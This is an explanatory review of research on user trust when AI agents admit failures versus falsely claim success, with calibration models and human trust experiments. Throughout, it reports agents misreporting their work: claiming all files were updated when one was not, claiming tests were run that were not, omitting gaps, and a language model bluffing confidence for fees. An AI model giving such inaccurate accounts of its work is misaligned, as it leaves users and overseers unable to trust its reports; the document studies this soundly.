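# User trust after AI systems admit failure or falsely claim success

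## Honest failure reports, false success reports and the ways users respond

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks for someone, such as editing files or sending messages. It usually finishes by writing a report of its work. Agents often fail at part of a task, and the report can then either disclose the failure or present the work as finished, leaving the user to find the gap later. Researchers have studied how people respond to each, first among human colleagues and operators of industrial automation, then with robots and decision aids, and only recently with AI agents.

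An agent asked to update 15 files may update only 14. It can then either name the file it missed or falsely report that all 15 are done. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. One user described finding that an agent had left one of 15 files without a working update after reporting otherwise. The new function was in the code, but nothing called it.

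### Four combinations of outcome and report

If the outcome is either success or failure, and the report likewise, there are four possibilities.

| | The agent reports success | The agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **It updated all 15 files** | Accurate success report | Underclaim |
| **It updated only 14** | Overclaim | Admitted failure |

Underclaims get little attention, but a similar case appears on Reddit, in which an agent told its user that it could not email anyone even though it had a working Gmail connection. Mittal and colleagues asked experienced agent users to rate the seriousness of 23 kinds of failure on a five-point scale. They rated the kind that includes this case as mild, at 1.83, though only 14 to 17 people rated each kind.

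An overclaim is a report that the work is more complete, correct or verified than it is. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use a narrower test that a researcher can apply to a log. They count an overclaim when the agent's final response conflicts with the record of its actions, without inferring intent. They also found that they needed three categories for reports on unfinished work, because some reports neither disclose the gap nor deny it, but list only what the agent did. They call these reports omissions and group them with explicit overclaims as misleading. Most of the incomplete jobs they examined had misleading reports.

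*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can finish a task and still misdescribe what it observed or what the files contain. An agent that updates all 15 files but claims to have run tests it never ran has also overclaimed.

How a user responds to a report depends as much on what the user knows as on what happened. A user who reads "all 15 are done" on the day of delivery cannot tell an overclaim from an accurate success report, so they have every reason to respond to both in the same way. Their response differs only with a *discovered overclaim*, one that the user later learns was false, and some overclaims are never discovered.

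### Trust and its grounds

Trust is a user's willingness to risk harm from a system's actions because they expect it to do well. This definition follows Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), a much-cited article about people at work. Accepting vulnerability is essential to trust, so being able to predict someone's behavior is not enough. For example, employees who can predict that their boss will punish whoever brings bad news will not risk bringing it.

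Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which one person judges another trustworthy. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. A manager may trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. *Benevolence* is the belief that the other person wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is the belief that the other person keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable, judged partly by whether their actions match their words. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company can harm a protégé's career.

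In the example, missing the file reflects on the system's ability. Claiming that all 15 are done reflects on its integrity, because its words don't match its deeds. The claim may also reflect on its benevolence, since Mayer and colleagues link benevolence to having no motive to lie. Later researchers accordingly distinguish a *competence violation*, a breach of trust that people attribute to a lack of skill or knowledge, from an *integrity violation*, which they attribute to a broken principle such as honesty. Integrity violations tend to do more damage to trust between people.

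None of this necessarily applies to software. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, observes that research on trust in automation has treated machines as having no motives and so has considered only their reliability and ability, while research on trust between people also covers the fear of exploitation. Work on robots now draws on both traditions. Someone who regards an agent as a tool may see a false report as a second malfunction.

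Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, is the standard attempt to apply trust to machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It replaces the three human grounds for trust, ability, integrity and benevolence, with *performance* (what the automation does), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it), respectively. The match between integrity and process is the loosest, because integrity in a person includes honesty, while process mostly means that a machine's algorithms suit the situation and that the operator can understand them. That was adequate for an autopilot, which does not write its own account of the flight. An AI agent does report on its own work, and this sense of process does not settle the question of honesty that a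 false report raises.

Lee and See explain why the damage might spread. People use one basis for trust to make inferences about another, so poor results can lead them to infer a poor mechanism or a poor intention behind it. Trust that rests on only one basis is also fragile. A user who knows an agent only by its record of finished jobs has no other reason to trust it when part of that record turns out to be false.

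### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the system's actual reliability, overall and case by case. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do *overtrust*, which leads to misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They call trust that falls short of the system's capability "distrust", but *undertrust* is clearer because the user may have some trust, just too little. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

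A single level of trust can be right on average and still be of little help. Lee and See therefore add *resolution*, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity*, meaning whether that trust is tied to particular functions and moments. Suppose the agent nearly always handles program code correctly but often skips configuration files. A user who expects it to miss about one file in 15, whatever the type, is right on average but will waste effort checking the code and check the configuration files too little.

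### How the four can move apart

*Reliance* means that the user accepts the system's work without checking or replacing it. *Satisfaction* is how the user rates an interaction, usually just after it. The 15 files distinguish all of these from trust, although ordinary speech does not.

A user who is falsely told that all 15 files are done is pleased, gives the agent five stars and ships the work. This user's satisfaction, trust and reliance are high, but their calibration is poor. Another user, told that the agent could not update one file, is annoyed, gives three stars, fixes the file by hand and now expects the agent to miss something occasionally and say so. If that expectation is right, this user is better calibrated than the first. A third user trusts the agent but reviews every change because their employer requires it, and a fourth expects errors but ships anyway because the deadline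 is in ten minutes.

Some users keep using AI for tasks they think it does badly. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI terrible at mathematics but went on using it. One explained: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that the average correlation between the two was quite low.

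Ratings of the same piece of work can also diverge. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five tasks with an AI agent and rate each task on several five-point scales. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, the students rated its success at 3.70, their trust at 3.10 and their wish that it would ask before acting at 4.65. Most thought the email was adequate or good, but they were bothered that the agent had sent it without a preview. In another task, the agent wrote a useful schedule but also saved a file without mentioning it, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. The researchers attribute the discomfort to the agent's failure to mention the file, not to the file itself. The study was small, lasted one session and had no single question about satisfaction (success and usefulness come closest), but a single overall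 rating would have hidden most of what these students thought.

### How researchers measure each one

Researchers usually measure trust, and almost always measure satisfaction, with questionnaires. A common choice is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) tested the scale on descriptions of current AI applications and shortened it to three items. Scores were higher when the described system performed well, and also when it showed integrity. This suggests the scale is sensitive to both, but if a score drops after users discover an overclaim, researchers cannot tell from the total whether users have lost faith in the agent's skill or in its honesty.

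Questionnaires also have more general weaknesses. Rezaei Khavas notes that participants may adjust their answers to fit what the experimenter seems to want, and that people report more trust in a robot in an imagined situation than they show when there is real risk. Most studies also give the questionnaire only once, at the end, so they don't capture how trust changes.

An experimenter can use a bet to measure how much a user trusts a report, for example by giving the user ten dollars and letting them stake any part of it on the claim that all 15 files are correct. A larger stake indicates more trust, but it also reflects how much the person likes to gamble, so a careful experimenter measures that separately.

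Acceptance of advice is the main behavioral measure in research on decision aids. In the judge-advisor setup, a participant makes a decision, sees the system's advice and then decides again. For numerical estimates, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a user guesses that 10 files are done, reads a report of 15 and then settles on 14, the weight of advice is (14 − 10) / (15 − 10), or 0.8. A weight of 0 would mean the user ignored the report, and 1 would mean they fully adopted its figure.

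Giving advice a high weight is good only if the advice is good. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments designed to take this into account. Some count *over-reliance* (accepting wrong advice) and *under-reliance* (rejecting right advice). But a participant who agrees with correct advice may have already known the answer, so about half of the experiments look only at cases where the person and the system disagree at first. They measure how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer despite incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not reveal whether someone can do either.

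These measures suit delegated work less well because they require a user who forms a judgment and keeps the final decision. Someone who hands over 15 files has usually formed no view of how each should turn out. For delegated work, it is more natural to measure whether users open the files, run the program or compare the old and new versions, and how long they spend checking. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' study, whose agent had made changes beyond the request, called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Those ratings suggest only a small loss of trust, but the participant now reviews every change before saving it and no longer relies on the agent's summary.

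Users sometimes check an answer they already believe. Students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to verify which assignment file to submit even though they believed the agent's answer, because the consequences of a mistake were too serious. Outside the laboratory, much checking leaves no trace. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how users scrutinize AI output in real conversations, cautions that conversation records show what people write next but largely not what they believe or later decide.

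Researchers seldom measure calibration directly. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the typical test varies how trustworthy a system is and records whether people's reliance changes to match. This test infers an attitude from behavior, and the low correlation Patton and Wickens found is a reason to be careful with that inference.

### Admission, apology, explanation and forewarning

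An agent that has missed one of 15 files can do several things that people call honest. It can admit the failure by saying, "I updated 14 files; the billing file is unchanged." It can apologize by expressing regret or accepting blame. It can explain the failure, for instance by saying that another program had locked the file. It could also have warned the user before the job started that it sometimes misses locked files.

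The user learns which file to fix only from the admission. An apology may contain no information, and users can tire of it. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection complained of an agent that apologized 64 times while stuck in a loop, and the researchers class excessive apology as a failure in its own right. A true explanation helps the user guess when the problem will recur, but an explanation can also work as an excuse. A forewarning lowers the user's expectations, so a later failure may disappoint them less. But it does not show whether this particular job failed, and an agent can give the warning, miss a file and still report that all 15 are done.

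Rezaei Khavas's review of robot studies reflects some of these differences by listing a robot's statements about its own reliability among the behaviors that form and maintain trust, and apologies, excuses and explanations among those that repair it after a failure. Single experiments often combine these behaviors. If a robot admits an error, apologizes and explains itself in one speech, and participants then trust it more than a silent robot, the result is evidence that the speech as a whole increased trust. To learn what the admission contributed, an experimenter would have to test it with and without each of the other parts.

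Does admitting failure make users less satisfied at first but lead to better-founded trust and better-placed reliance later? When the agent delivers its report, a user who reads an admitted failure gets bad news and perhaps more work, while a user who reads an overclaim gets neither and could well be more satisfied. Later, the second user may discover the missing file, perhaps after relying on it, whereas the first has had a chance to learn how far to trust the agent's reports.

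## What an honest failure report is worth to the user

A user who knew how often an agent succeeds, and how often it admits failure when it fails, could calculate how much to trust its reports. Real users don't have exact figures, but the calculation is still a useful standard for judging their behavior. It shows when checking is worth the time and how much one admitted failure or one discovered false claim of success should change a user's trust.

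### How far to believe "done"

Let p be the agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes correctly. Let h be its *candor rate*, the share of its failures that it reports as failures. Assume for now that the agent never reports failure after succeeding (such false admissions would act as false alarms). Every success then produces a "done" report, and so does every failure the agent does not admit. Those unadmitted failures make up (1 − p)(1 − h) of all tasks, so the chance that a "done" report is true is

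P(success | "done") = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − h))

Here are three agents that each do 100 tasks and succeed at 80 of them:

| Candor rate | Admitted failures | "Done" reports | False "done" reports | Chance that "done" is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 88.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80% |

The agents are equally skilled, but their reports differ in usefulness. An agent with a candor rate of 0 says "done" every time, even when it fails, so its report adds nothing to what the user knew from the success rate. Each admitted failure identifies a task to redo and makes the remaining "done" reports easier to believe.

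### When checking pays

Suppose that checking a task takes 5 minutes, and that an unnoticed failure wastes 60 more minutes of the user's time than one caught right away. Checking then saves time on average if more than 5/60, or 1 in 12, of the "done" reports are false. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, that means a candor rate (the share of its failures that it admits) below about 0.64. Below that rate, the user has to check every "done" report, because they can't tell which ones are false.

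The best policy changes abruptly at this threshold, although the total time lost changes little. At a candor rate of 0.65, the user does best to check nothing and lose 420 minutes per 100 tasks to seven unnoticed failures. At 0.60, the user does best to check all 88 "done" reports, which takes 440 minutes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find similar jumps in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, using a more general model in which a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. A very small difference in the worker's ability to catch errors can move a rational worker from checking to not checking.

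The threshold also means that partial candor saves the user little time. Raising the rate from 0 to 0.6 saves only 60 minutes per 100 tasks, because the user still has to check every "done" report, even though there are fewer of them. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 saves another 440 minutes.

The more often an agent succeeds, the less candor the user needs from it. An agent that succeeds half the time must admit more than about 91% of its failures before the user can stop checking its work, while one that succeeds 90% of the time must admit only about 18%. With these costs, a user whose agent succeeds more than 11 times in 12 should accept its work unchecked, even if the agent never admits a failure and the user sometimes ships bad work as a result.

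### Trading skill for candor

A candid agent that succeeds 80% of the time and admits every failure can save the user more time than a skilled agent that succeeds 90% of the time and never admits one. Over 100 tasks, the candid agent leaves 20 failures to redo and nothing to check. The skilled agent leaves only 10 failures, but 1 in 10 of its "done" reports is false. That is above the 1 in 12 threshold, so the user spends 500 minutes checking its work. The candid agent requires 10 more redos but no checking, so it takes less of the user's time if each redo takes less than 50 minutes.

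If the fix is one missing file, the candid agent easily saves the user more time, but if it is a day's work, the more skilled agent does. Against an even more skilled agent, the candid agent saves time only on shorter fixes. If that agent succeeded 95% of the time, the user would stop checking its work and lose 300 minutes to five unnoticed failures, and the candid agent would save time only if a redo took less than 20 minutes.

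Measurements of AI tools show a similar trade between accuracy and the amount of review needed. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks of the kind that financial firms do every day, and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep remaining errors to about 1%. A plain tool did not show which answers were doubtful, so the reviewer had to read everything. When the tool had to cite its sources, state its confidence and decline questions that the document could not answer, the reviewer had to read only 49% of the output, although accuracy was slightly lower (94.8% against 96.2%). This reduced review kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 cases. Stated confidence is not an admission of failure, but it also helps the reviewer separate work that needs attention from work that probably doesn't.

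### Learning about skill and candor together

In practice, users have to estimate both rates from experience. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent each estimate, since it describes beliefs about a rate between 0 and 1 using two counts. For skill, Beta(8,2) roughly describes the belief of someone who has seen eight successes and two failures, and its average is 8/10. Each new observation adds one to the matching count.

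Researchers have already used this method to model how people's trust in machines changes. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) treats a person's trust in a robot as a Beta distribution that shifts after each task. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fits a version of this model to each participant over 100 trials with an automated threat detector, and weights failures and successes differently. Both models track a single quantity that rises with success and falls with failure, so they would need a second distribution, for candor, to distinguish failures the machine admits from those it conceals.

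Suppose a user starts with Beta(8,2) for skill and Beta(4,1) for candor, so that both estimates average 0.80, and treats the two as unrelated. The next task fails with probability 0.20, and the agent conceals a failure with probability 0.20, so there is a 4% chance of an overclaim and an 84% chance of a "done" report of any kind. The user should expect 4/84, or 4.8%, of "done" reports to be false. One more task then changes the estimates as follows:

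| What the user learns | Skill | Candor | Expected share of false "done" reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| A check confirms a success | 0.82 | 0.80 | 4.3% |
| The agent admits a failure | 0.73 | 0.83 | 5.9% |
| The user discovers an overclaim | 0.73 | 0.67 | 11.1% |

An admitted failure and a discovered overclaim lower the user's estimate of the agent's skill by the same amount. Even an admitted failure makes the next "done" report slightly less believable, because an agent that fails more often has more failures to conceal. The admission also raises the user's estimate of the agent's candor, which partly offsets this effect. Without that increase, the expected share of false "done" reports would be 7.0%. A discovered overclaim lowers both estimates and raises the expected share past 8.3%, the level above which checking is worthwhile, so a user who accepted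 the agent's last report has reason to check the next one.

Admitted failures would take much longer to have that effect. Six in a row bring this user exactly to the threshold, by which time they expect the agent to fail half the time and may have stopped using it. Two confirmed successes bring the expected share of false reports back to 4.8% after one admitted failure, compared with twelve after one discovered overclaim. These figures assume the user only counts outcomes, so any extra weight they give to a lie out of resentment would widen the difference.

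### What successes cannot teach

In the table, a confirmed success leaves the candor estimate at 0.80, because an honest agent and a dishonest one would file the same report after succeeding. Users can therefore learn about candor only from failures, which occur in about one of every 20 tasks if the agent succeeds 95% of the time. The twelve successes that make up for an overclaim do so entirely by raising the estimate of skill. After them, the user expects fewer failures but has no more reason than before to think the agent will admit them.

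Users who never check an agent's work can't tell whether it reports few failures because it rarely fails or because it hides some of them. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and admits every failure will report failure in 5 tasks out of 100, and so will an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and admits half its failures. But the first agent's "done" is always true, while about 1 in 19 of the second's is false. Occasional checks can reveal this difference, so they have some value even when no single check justifies the effort by itself.

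An overclaim is worse if the user never discovers it. If the user counts the report as a success, their estimate of the agent's skill rises to 0.82 when it should have fallen to 0.73, and they expect 4.3% of later "done" reports to be false, rather than the 11.1% they would expect if they knew about the failure. A more careful user, who allows for the chance that an unchecked report is false, would raise their skill estimate a little less and lower their candor estimate very slightly. They would still trust the agent more after a concealed failure than before it.

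When the user discovers an overclaim, they also have reason to doubt work they have already accepted. The chance that an earlier, unchecked "done" report was false rises from 4.8% to 11.1%, the same as for the next report, because the agent's skill and candor are constant in the model. If a late check could still prevent most of the damage, the user should go back and check the earlier work. An admitted failure raises the chance only to 5.9%, which is too low to justify reopening old work.

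Scientists seem to treat one another's work similarly. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) covered 1,737 authors with a single retraction each and compared citations to their earlier, unretracted papers with citations to closely matched papers. When someone else had exposed the problem, citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year. When the authors had reported the error themselves, the earlier papers had no statistically significant loss. The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations either way. Lu and colleagues point out that self-reported errors may also be more innocent, so the difference may not be entirely a reward for candor.

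### If the assumptions fail

The user in these examples checks without error, knows the costs, and believes that skill and candor are unrelated and constant across tasks. None of these assumptions holds for real users, and some of the results depend on them more than others do.

A check that catches only half of all false reports saves half as much, so it is worthwhile only when more than 1 in 6 "done" reports is false. The user who has just discovered an overclaim, and now expects 11.1% of these reports to be false, should not check. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the candor rate below which checking is worthwhile falls from 0.64 to 0.20. Users who check poorly therefore have reason to check less and need the agent's candor more, since they have no good substitute for it. They also learn less, because they count any overclaim they miss as a success. Huang and colleagues add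 that finding an error is worth less if the worker cannot then redo the task successfully.

The time lost to an unnoticed failure matters as much as how often reports are false. If each one wasted 600 minutes, checking would save time overall as soon as more than 1 in 120 reports was false, and the user should have been checking from the start. In long tasks, the loss also depends on when the user finds the error. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, note that one mistake can spoil every later step. They built a model for scheduling pauses in which the user confirms the agent's work, based on the time spent confirming and the time spent finding errors, correcting them and redoing work. When 48 people supervised agents with and without these pauses, the pauses cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred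 them. An agent that promptly admitted a failure would give the user the same benefit without a scheduled pause, and an earlier admission would save more work.

The more experience a user has with an agent, the less a single event should change their estimates. The starting counts above describe someone who has seen only a few tasks. With ten times as much experience and the same averages, Beta(80,20) and Beta(40,10), one discovered overclaim would raise the expected share of false reports only from 4.8% to 5.4%, and the user should carry on without checking. Under this model, a long-standing user who abandons an agent after one overclaim is overreacting, unless they think the agent has changed or was deceiving them deliberately.

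The assumption that skill and candor are unrelated is probably the weakest, because an agent can admit only the failures it detects. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined how ten agents that work through a computer's command line checked their own solutions. When a self-check signaled an error, it was right 92.65% of the time on average, but many wrong solutions passed. An agent that detected 60% of its failures and reported all of those would have a candor rate of 0.6. In the main example, the user would still have to check everything, even though the agent had concealed no failure it knew about. Knowing whether an overclaim came from dishonesty or a missed error wouldn't change the decision to check, but it would help predict what the agent will do next, especially if its reports depend on what it stands to gain.

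### Reports from an agent with something to gain

So far we have treated the candor rate as a fixed habit, but economists have long studied advisers who choose when to be honest. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the listener finds out after each round whether the advice was true. The listener cannot tell from words alone which kind of adviser it is, so the adviser has to build credibility through a record of accurate advice.

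The listener's reasoning follows the formula for "done" reports, with "friend" in place of "success". If q is the initial chance that the adviser is a friend, and an enemy would lie with probability x, then after one true report

P(friend | true report) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − x))

If the chance of a friend starts at 80% (q = 0.8) and an enemy would lie half the time (x = 0.5), one true report raises the chance of a friend to 88.9%. But if an enemy would also tell the truth in this round, x is 0 and the chance stays at 80%. An enemy may well tell the truth while little is at stake, so that it is believed later when it has more to gain from a lie. Sobel works out when an enemy gains by using up its reputation on a lie. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in such models as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

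Sobel's listener should react to a lie far more severely than the user in the counting example. Friends never lie in Sobel's model, so a single lie proves that the adviser is an enemy, and no later run of true reports can change that. In the counting example, one overclaim lowers the candor estimate only from 0.80 to 0.67. A user who assumes a fixed candor rate can also carry trust over from small jobs to large ones, whereas Sobel's listener should be wary when the stakes suddenly rise, even after a good record.

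Sobel's result is weaker when advisers can make honest mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose information is unreliable, such as market commentators with inside knowledge. A false statement might then be an honest error, so an opportunist can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Users have the same difficulty telling error from deception when AI agents miss their own failures.

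*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models AI delegation in terms of both the agent's skill and its honesty. Before each task, the agent privately learns whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user either does the task herself or pays the agent to try, and she sees how the agent performs only if she delegates. An honest agent always reports what it knows, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. In the paper's two-round game, strategic agents never settle on honest reporting. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without losing her trust. A false "done" report is harder to blame on bad luck, since a check can show that the file never changed, but the agent could still have made an honest mistake.

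Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and it bluffed more once the immediate fee counted for enough compared with future ones. The user in these runs was a mathematical rule, so the results show how the agent behaves and how much a user would lose, but not how people react. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, 71% of that loss would remain, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed. Similarly, a user who knows that the skilled agent never admits failure can avoid being fooled, but still has to spend the 500 minutes checking.

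## Why people judge a lie more harshly than a mistake

Psychologists have found that people often react to serious dishonesty more like Sobel's listener, who would never believe the adviser again after discovering an overclaim, than like a user who only counts outcomes and would treat it as one more observation. Their evidence concerns judgments of people and companies, though later researchers have tried some of the same experiments with robots.

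### What a single act reveals

In 1979 the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed that people hold rough rules, which they called schemas, about what each kind of person can do. A *hierarchically restrictive* schema assumes that people at one end of a trait are limited in how they can behave, while people at the other end are not. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) applies this idea to skill and honesty.

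With skill, the people who lack it are limited in how they can perform. A strong chess player can play well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, but a weak one can only play badly. One brilliant game is therefore strong evidence of skill, while one poor game is only weak evidence against it, because both players can play badly.

Observers expect an honest person to tell the truth whatever the incentives, and a dishonest person to lie only when lying benefits them. They therefore treat one lie as strong evidence of low integrity but learn little from one true statement. Kim and colleagues note that people see someone who embezzles once as an embezzler even if that person steals nothing for years, just as they see someone who hits one home run as a home run hitter even if that person strikes out afterward.

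Some invented numbers show how lopsided these inferences can be. Suppose that a skilled person solves a certain hard problem half the time and an unskilled person 2% of the time. Suppose also that, when a lie would pay, a dishonest person lies half the time and an honest person 2% of the time. An observer who starts at 50% should then conclude the following from one act:

| What the observer sees | What the observer should believe |
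|---|---|
| The person solves the problem | 96% likely to be skilled |
| The person fails to solve it | 34% likely to be skilled |
| The person tells the truth when a lie would pay | 66% likely to be honest |
| The person lies | 4% likely to be honest |

The difference is even clearer when the person tries to recover. After a failure, one success raises the chance that the person is skilled to 93%. After a lie, one honest statement raises the chance that the person is honest to only 7%, and five are needed to bring that chance back above 50%. An observer can reach these conclusions without resentment, just by assuming that honest people very rarely lie.

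In *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov argue that the whole asymmetry arises because people give more weight to behavior they think is rare, and that people see both great skill and immorality as rare. If so, people should penalize a lie less when they believe that such lies are common. A user who knew how common misleading reports were in Smyth and colleagues' study would learn less from catching one agent in an overclaim.

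This account of how people judge skill may also fit agents poorly. Updating 15 files is easy, so a failure reveals more about an agent's skill than a success does. People also excuse a skilled person's failure as a lack of effort or a bad day, but neither excuse comes naturally for software. Users may therefore be less forgiving of an agent's mistakes than of a colleague's, which would narrow the gap between how harshly they judge an agent's mistakes and its lies.

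The account of honesty seems to work best for flagrant acts. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports four studies of moderate traits and behavior, with Italian and American participants. Participants thought a moral person was more likely to act immorally than an immoral person was to act morally, the reverse of what the schema predicts. If people expect a fairly honest person to slip occasionally, they learn little about that person from a small slip. They might likewise tolerate a report that somewhat exaggerates how carefully an agent checked its work, but they probably would not tolerate a claim that it ran tests it never ran.

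Dishonesty can also affect how people judge skill. *If Immoral Then Unable* (Mattavelli, Brambilla and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,418 participants in total. In one, people gave examples of good and bad behavior related to either morality or ability, then rated each example on the other quality. Immoral behavior lowered their view of a person's ability more than incompetent behavior lowered their view of a person's morality. Another experiment suggested that this is partly because immoral behavior seems more threatening.

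### The accountant who denied it

Kim and colleagues tested how someone accused of wrongdoing should respond. In their first experiment, 200 students in business courses played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a videotaped interview with a candidate. In the video, the recruiter said the candidate's references had reported that she once filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she had not known the relevant tax code (a competence violation), and others heard that she had done it on purpose (an integrity violation). The candidate then either apologized, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The recruiter had only hearsay, so the students could not tell whether the candidate was guilty.

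In a pilot study with 71 other students, the recruiter's accusation of deliberate misreporting was enough on its own to lower the candidate's average integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14 out of 7.

In the second experiment, 444 students watched the same interviews and then read a memo saying that the state accountancy board had found her either guilty or innocent. Here are the average ratings of her integrity, and of how likely the students were to hire her, when the accusation was unproven (the first experiment) and when the board found her guilty (the second):

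| Accusation and response | Integrity, unproven | Hiring, unproven | Integrity, guilty | Hiring, guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tax code; apologized | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Did not know the tax code; denied it | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Misreported on purpose; apologized | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Misreported on purpose; denied it | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

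While the accusation was unproven, an apology worked better for the competence violation and a denial worked better for the integrity violation. Kim and colleagues argue that an apology confirms guilt but also signals an intention to do better, and that people give more weight to the intention when the problem is a gap in knowledge and more weight to the guilt when the problem is dishonesty. The pattern was much clearer in judgments of the candidate's integrity than in judgments about hiring, and it did not appear in ratings of the candidate's competence.

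When the board found that the candidate really had made a mistake, students rated her integrity at 4.60 if she had apologized for not knowing the tax code, but at 2.62 if she had denied the mistake. The rating after a false denial was almost the same as the 2.63 given to the candidate who admitted misreporting on purpose. The denial had turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. It hardly changed how the students rated her competence, which was 4.30 after an apology and 4.10 after a denial.

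When the candidate had misreported on purpose, the students rated her integrity about the same whether she admitted it (2.63) or falsely denied it (2.72). Their willingness to take risks with her was also similar (2.90 and 3.05). Kim and colleagues call this leniency toward false denials irrational and warn that it gives guilty people too little reason to confess. A possible explanation, based on the schema account, is that the students already saw her as dishonest because she had misreported deliberately, so the lie did little to change their opinion.

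But the lie did hurt her in other ways. The students' willingness to hire her was 4.07 after an admission and 2.82 after a false denial, almost as large a difference as for the competence violation. They also rated her competence lower after the denial, at 5.11 instead of 5.78. They apparently thought both versions of the candidate equally dishonest, but still preferred to hire the one who had admitted the violation.

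Apologizing for something she was later cleared of hurt the candidate only when the accusation was of dishonesty. When the board cleared her of misreporting on purpose, her integrity rating was 3.39 if she had apologized and 5.30 if she had denied it. When it cleared her of not knowing the tax code, an earlier apology did no damage (5.34, compared with 5.07 after a denial). This fits Mittal and colleagues' study, in which agent users judged an underclaim mildly.

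One weakness of the second experiment is that the board's guilty ruling used the word "malfeasance" whichever accusation the students had heard. The word suggests deliberate wrongdoing, so for the competence violation it may have made the candidate who denied a mistake look worse than she otherwise would have.

### From the accountant to the agent

An agent that misses one of 15 files and reports that all are done is most like the candidate who denied a competence violation before the board found her guilty. The missed file shows a lack of skill, the false report is the denial, and the user's later check corresponds to the board's ruling. If people judged agents as these students judged the candidate, an agent that admitted missing the file would keep most of its reputation for honesty, while one that concealed it would seem dishonest and users would be less willing to give it another job.

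This comparison has several limits. The candidate was responding to an accusation, whereas an agent writes its report before anyone suspects a problem. Its user may rely on the false report for days, and may then be angrier than a manager who has lost nothing. The candidate also knew her denial was false, but an agent may not have noticed that it missed a file. Her apology included regret and a promise, so the experiment does not show how much an admission alone would help.

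The results also suggest that an admission helps more if it comes before any false claim. An agent that writes "I did not run the tests" in its first report admits only that the work is incomplete. If it first claims that the tests passed and later admits that it never ran them, its admission is closer to one of deliberate misreporting. The candidate who admitted to deliberate misreporting still had a very low integrity rating.

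An omission neither admits nor denies a failure, and the closest case in research on people is a refusal to comment. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compared this response with apology and denial, and found that refusing to comment, like apologizing, was a poor response to an accusation of dishonesty. The comparison with AI agents is loose because refusing to comment draws attention to the question, while a user may never notice what an agent's report leaves out.

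### When the evidence is not conclusive

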